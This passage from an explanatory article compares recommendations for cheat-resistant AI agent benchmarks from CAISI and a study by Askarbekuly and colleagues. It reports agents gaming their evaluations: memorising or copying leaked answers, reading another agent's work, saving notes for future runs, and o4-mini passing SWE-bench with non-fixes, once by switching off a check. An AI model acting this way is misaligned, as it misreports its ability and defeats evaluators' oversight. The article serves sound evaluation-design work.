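Keeping the data private makes faults harder for outsiders to find. Researchers could find wrongly accepted patches in SWE-bench because its tests were public. As a compromise, CAISI suggests that evaluators publish records of agents' work on a representative subset of tasks and keep the rest hidden. When users discovered that SWE-bench agents could find fixes in a repository's history, they could check how much this had affected the leaderboard because the agents' records were public.

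Writing private tasks also takes a lot of work. OpenAI calls the approach "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary". A public body could provide the data instead. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, has a voluntary programme that tests models on blind data (Defense One, 2026). The programme starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

### New cases of the same kind

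A random split doesn't test whether a method works under new conditions. In the instrument example, the general method scores 95% on hidden files but drops to 75% on a noisier instrument.

To measure this kind of transfer, an evaluator has to hold out whole groups of cases. The satellite-image study withholds data by region, scene or image, depending on the task. Splitting by region tests the method in a new place, but splitting by image can put pictures of the same area in both the supplied and the withheld data. In the sealed worlds in particle physics, the detector's behaviour also varies.

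If the laboratory asks for a script for all instruments of this type, it can test each script on equal numbers of files from the original instrument and the noisier one. The general method then averages 85%, the tuned script 45% and the lookup table 0%. Separate results for each instrument are more useful, because a low average could mean that a script did poorly on both instruments or failed only on the noisier one.

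### CAISI's advice and the five design rules

Askarbekuly and colleagues, like CAISI, base their advice on failures in their own evaluations. Their Quran study ends with five rules, and the table compares each with CAISI's nearest recommendation.

| Rule from the Quran study | Failure that prompted it | CAISI's nearest advice |
|---|---|---|
| Score finished programs on held-out data and report the gap | Codex memorised answers for the supplied recordings | Consider held-out tests |
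| Never print correct answers in failure reports | Codex copied the verse numbers that the scoring program printed | Remove files that leak solutions |
| Isolate every run by construction, not by instruction | A Codex run read another agent's unfinished program | Restrict internet access and state clear rules |
| Check the agent's own memory and settings | Claude Code twice saved notes for "future runs" | Review records of each run |
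| Report the parts of a score and fix predictions in advance | One recording reversed the ranking | Publish how reviewers checked the runs |

The main disagreement is about held-out data. Askarbekuly and colleagues insist on it, whereas CAISI lists it among several options and says only that it "could potentially help" detect hard-coding. CAISI may be less insistent because it mostly ran benchmarks that other people had designed and found successful cheating to be fairly rare.

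CAISI gives more weight to reading records of what agents did, with language models flagging suspicious cases for people to check. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI's review found that OpenAI's o4-mini had passed the hidden tests on 5 of 498 tasks with patches that clearly didn't fix the problem. In one, the model was supposed to stop an internal check from failing, and it switched the check off.

The two also differ on how much to rely on instructions. CAISI rewrites unclear rules in its prompts and recommends failing agents that break them, while Askarbekuly and colleagues prefer to isolate each run so that agents cannot break the rules.

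Some of this advice is supported by evidence, and the rest is based only on experience. In the table below, a fix counts as tested if someone measured whether it catches bad submissions or weak tasks.

| Fix | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden cases | Tested | OWE-Bench, SpecBench and others scored the same submissions on both sets |
| Random inputs and a reference program | Tested on short exercises | HumanEval+ rejected programs that the original tests had accepted |
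| Attempts to cheat before release | Tested | *Terminal Wrench* found hundreds of exploitable tasks |
| Deliberately wrong submissions | Tested on a small scale | *Accelerate Bench* used eight, on two tasks |
| Hidden data, answer-free feedback, disclosure and isolation | Tested only together | Hard-coding disappeared in the Quran study |
| Asking for a program instead of an answer | Recommended | Bercovich's experience as a reviewer |
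| Checking an agent's memory | Recommended | Two incidents, neither of which affected a result |
| Sharing records for a subset of tasks | Recommended | CAISI's experience with public SWE-bench records |

CAISI also reports that clearer rules reduced false alarms in its reviews, but gives no figures. Its advice is still developing. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a broader draft until the end of March 2026 and described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".
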